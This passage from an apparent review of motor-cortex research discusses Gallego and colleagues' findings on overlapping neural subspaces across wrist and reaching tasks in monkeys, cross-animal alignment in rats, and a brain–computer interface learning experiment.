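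A unit's activity in one task correlated only weakly with its activity in another, with average correlations of 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the reaching tasks. But the subspaces were similar. Their first three principal angles averaged 8°, 11° and 15°, below the significance thresholds of 31°, 39° and 45° from surrogate data that kept the patterns over time and targets but not the covariance between neurons. The components from one task also captured 83% as much variance in another task as that task's own components did. This ratio, which is the alignment index under another name, was far above the values for random subspaces.

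Similar muscle activity did not explain the overlap, because the subspaces for muscle activity were much less aligned across tasks. The result also did not depend on a few electrodes, since the subspaces changed little when Gallego and colleagues used only 60% of the units. But all the units in a session came from one small array, so neurons outside the array might still separate the tasks.

Progress through a trial was a more important common factor. Gallego and colleagues divided the wrist activity into components related to time, target, task, or task and target together. Components related only to time or target contained 59% of the variance in one monkey and 66% in another. The time components followed almost the same course in every task and explained more variance than the target components, but the target components predicted muscle activity about 2.5 times more accurately. Much of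 the overlap therefore reflects the general sequence of preparing and making a movement, just as a dominant feature raised the similarity score in the artificial networks. The target components show a more specific similarity, because two of them predicted muscle activity about half as well as all 12 components together.

The overlap also depends on which movements researchers compare. Gallego and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of mice, in which reaching and walking on a treadmill used perpendicular subspaces. They suggest that the motor cortex controls walking less directly than reaching.

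Neurons in different animals do not correspond, so researchers have to align the animals' activity before comparing it. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* reports that a decoder trained on one rat worked on another after the researchers aligned the rats' low-dimensional activity. As with artificial networks, such a result is weaker evidence of similarity when the alignment is more flexible.

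Gallego and colleagues also describe a brain–computer interface experiment that comes closer to testing what a subspace does. Monkeys moved a cursor through a decoder that converted their neural activity into movement. When the researchers changed the decoder, the monkeys adapted much more easily if the new version required combinations of existing activity patterns than if it required patterns outside their usual subspace. The subspace therefore limits what the animals can quickly learn to produce. Because the researchers chose how activity would move the cursor, the experiment does not show which directions the brain uses to control the arm.
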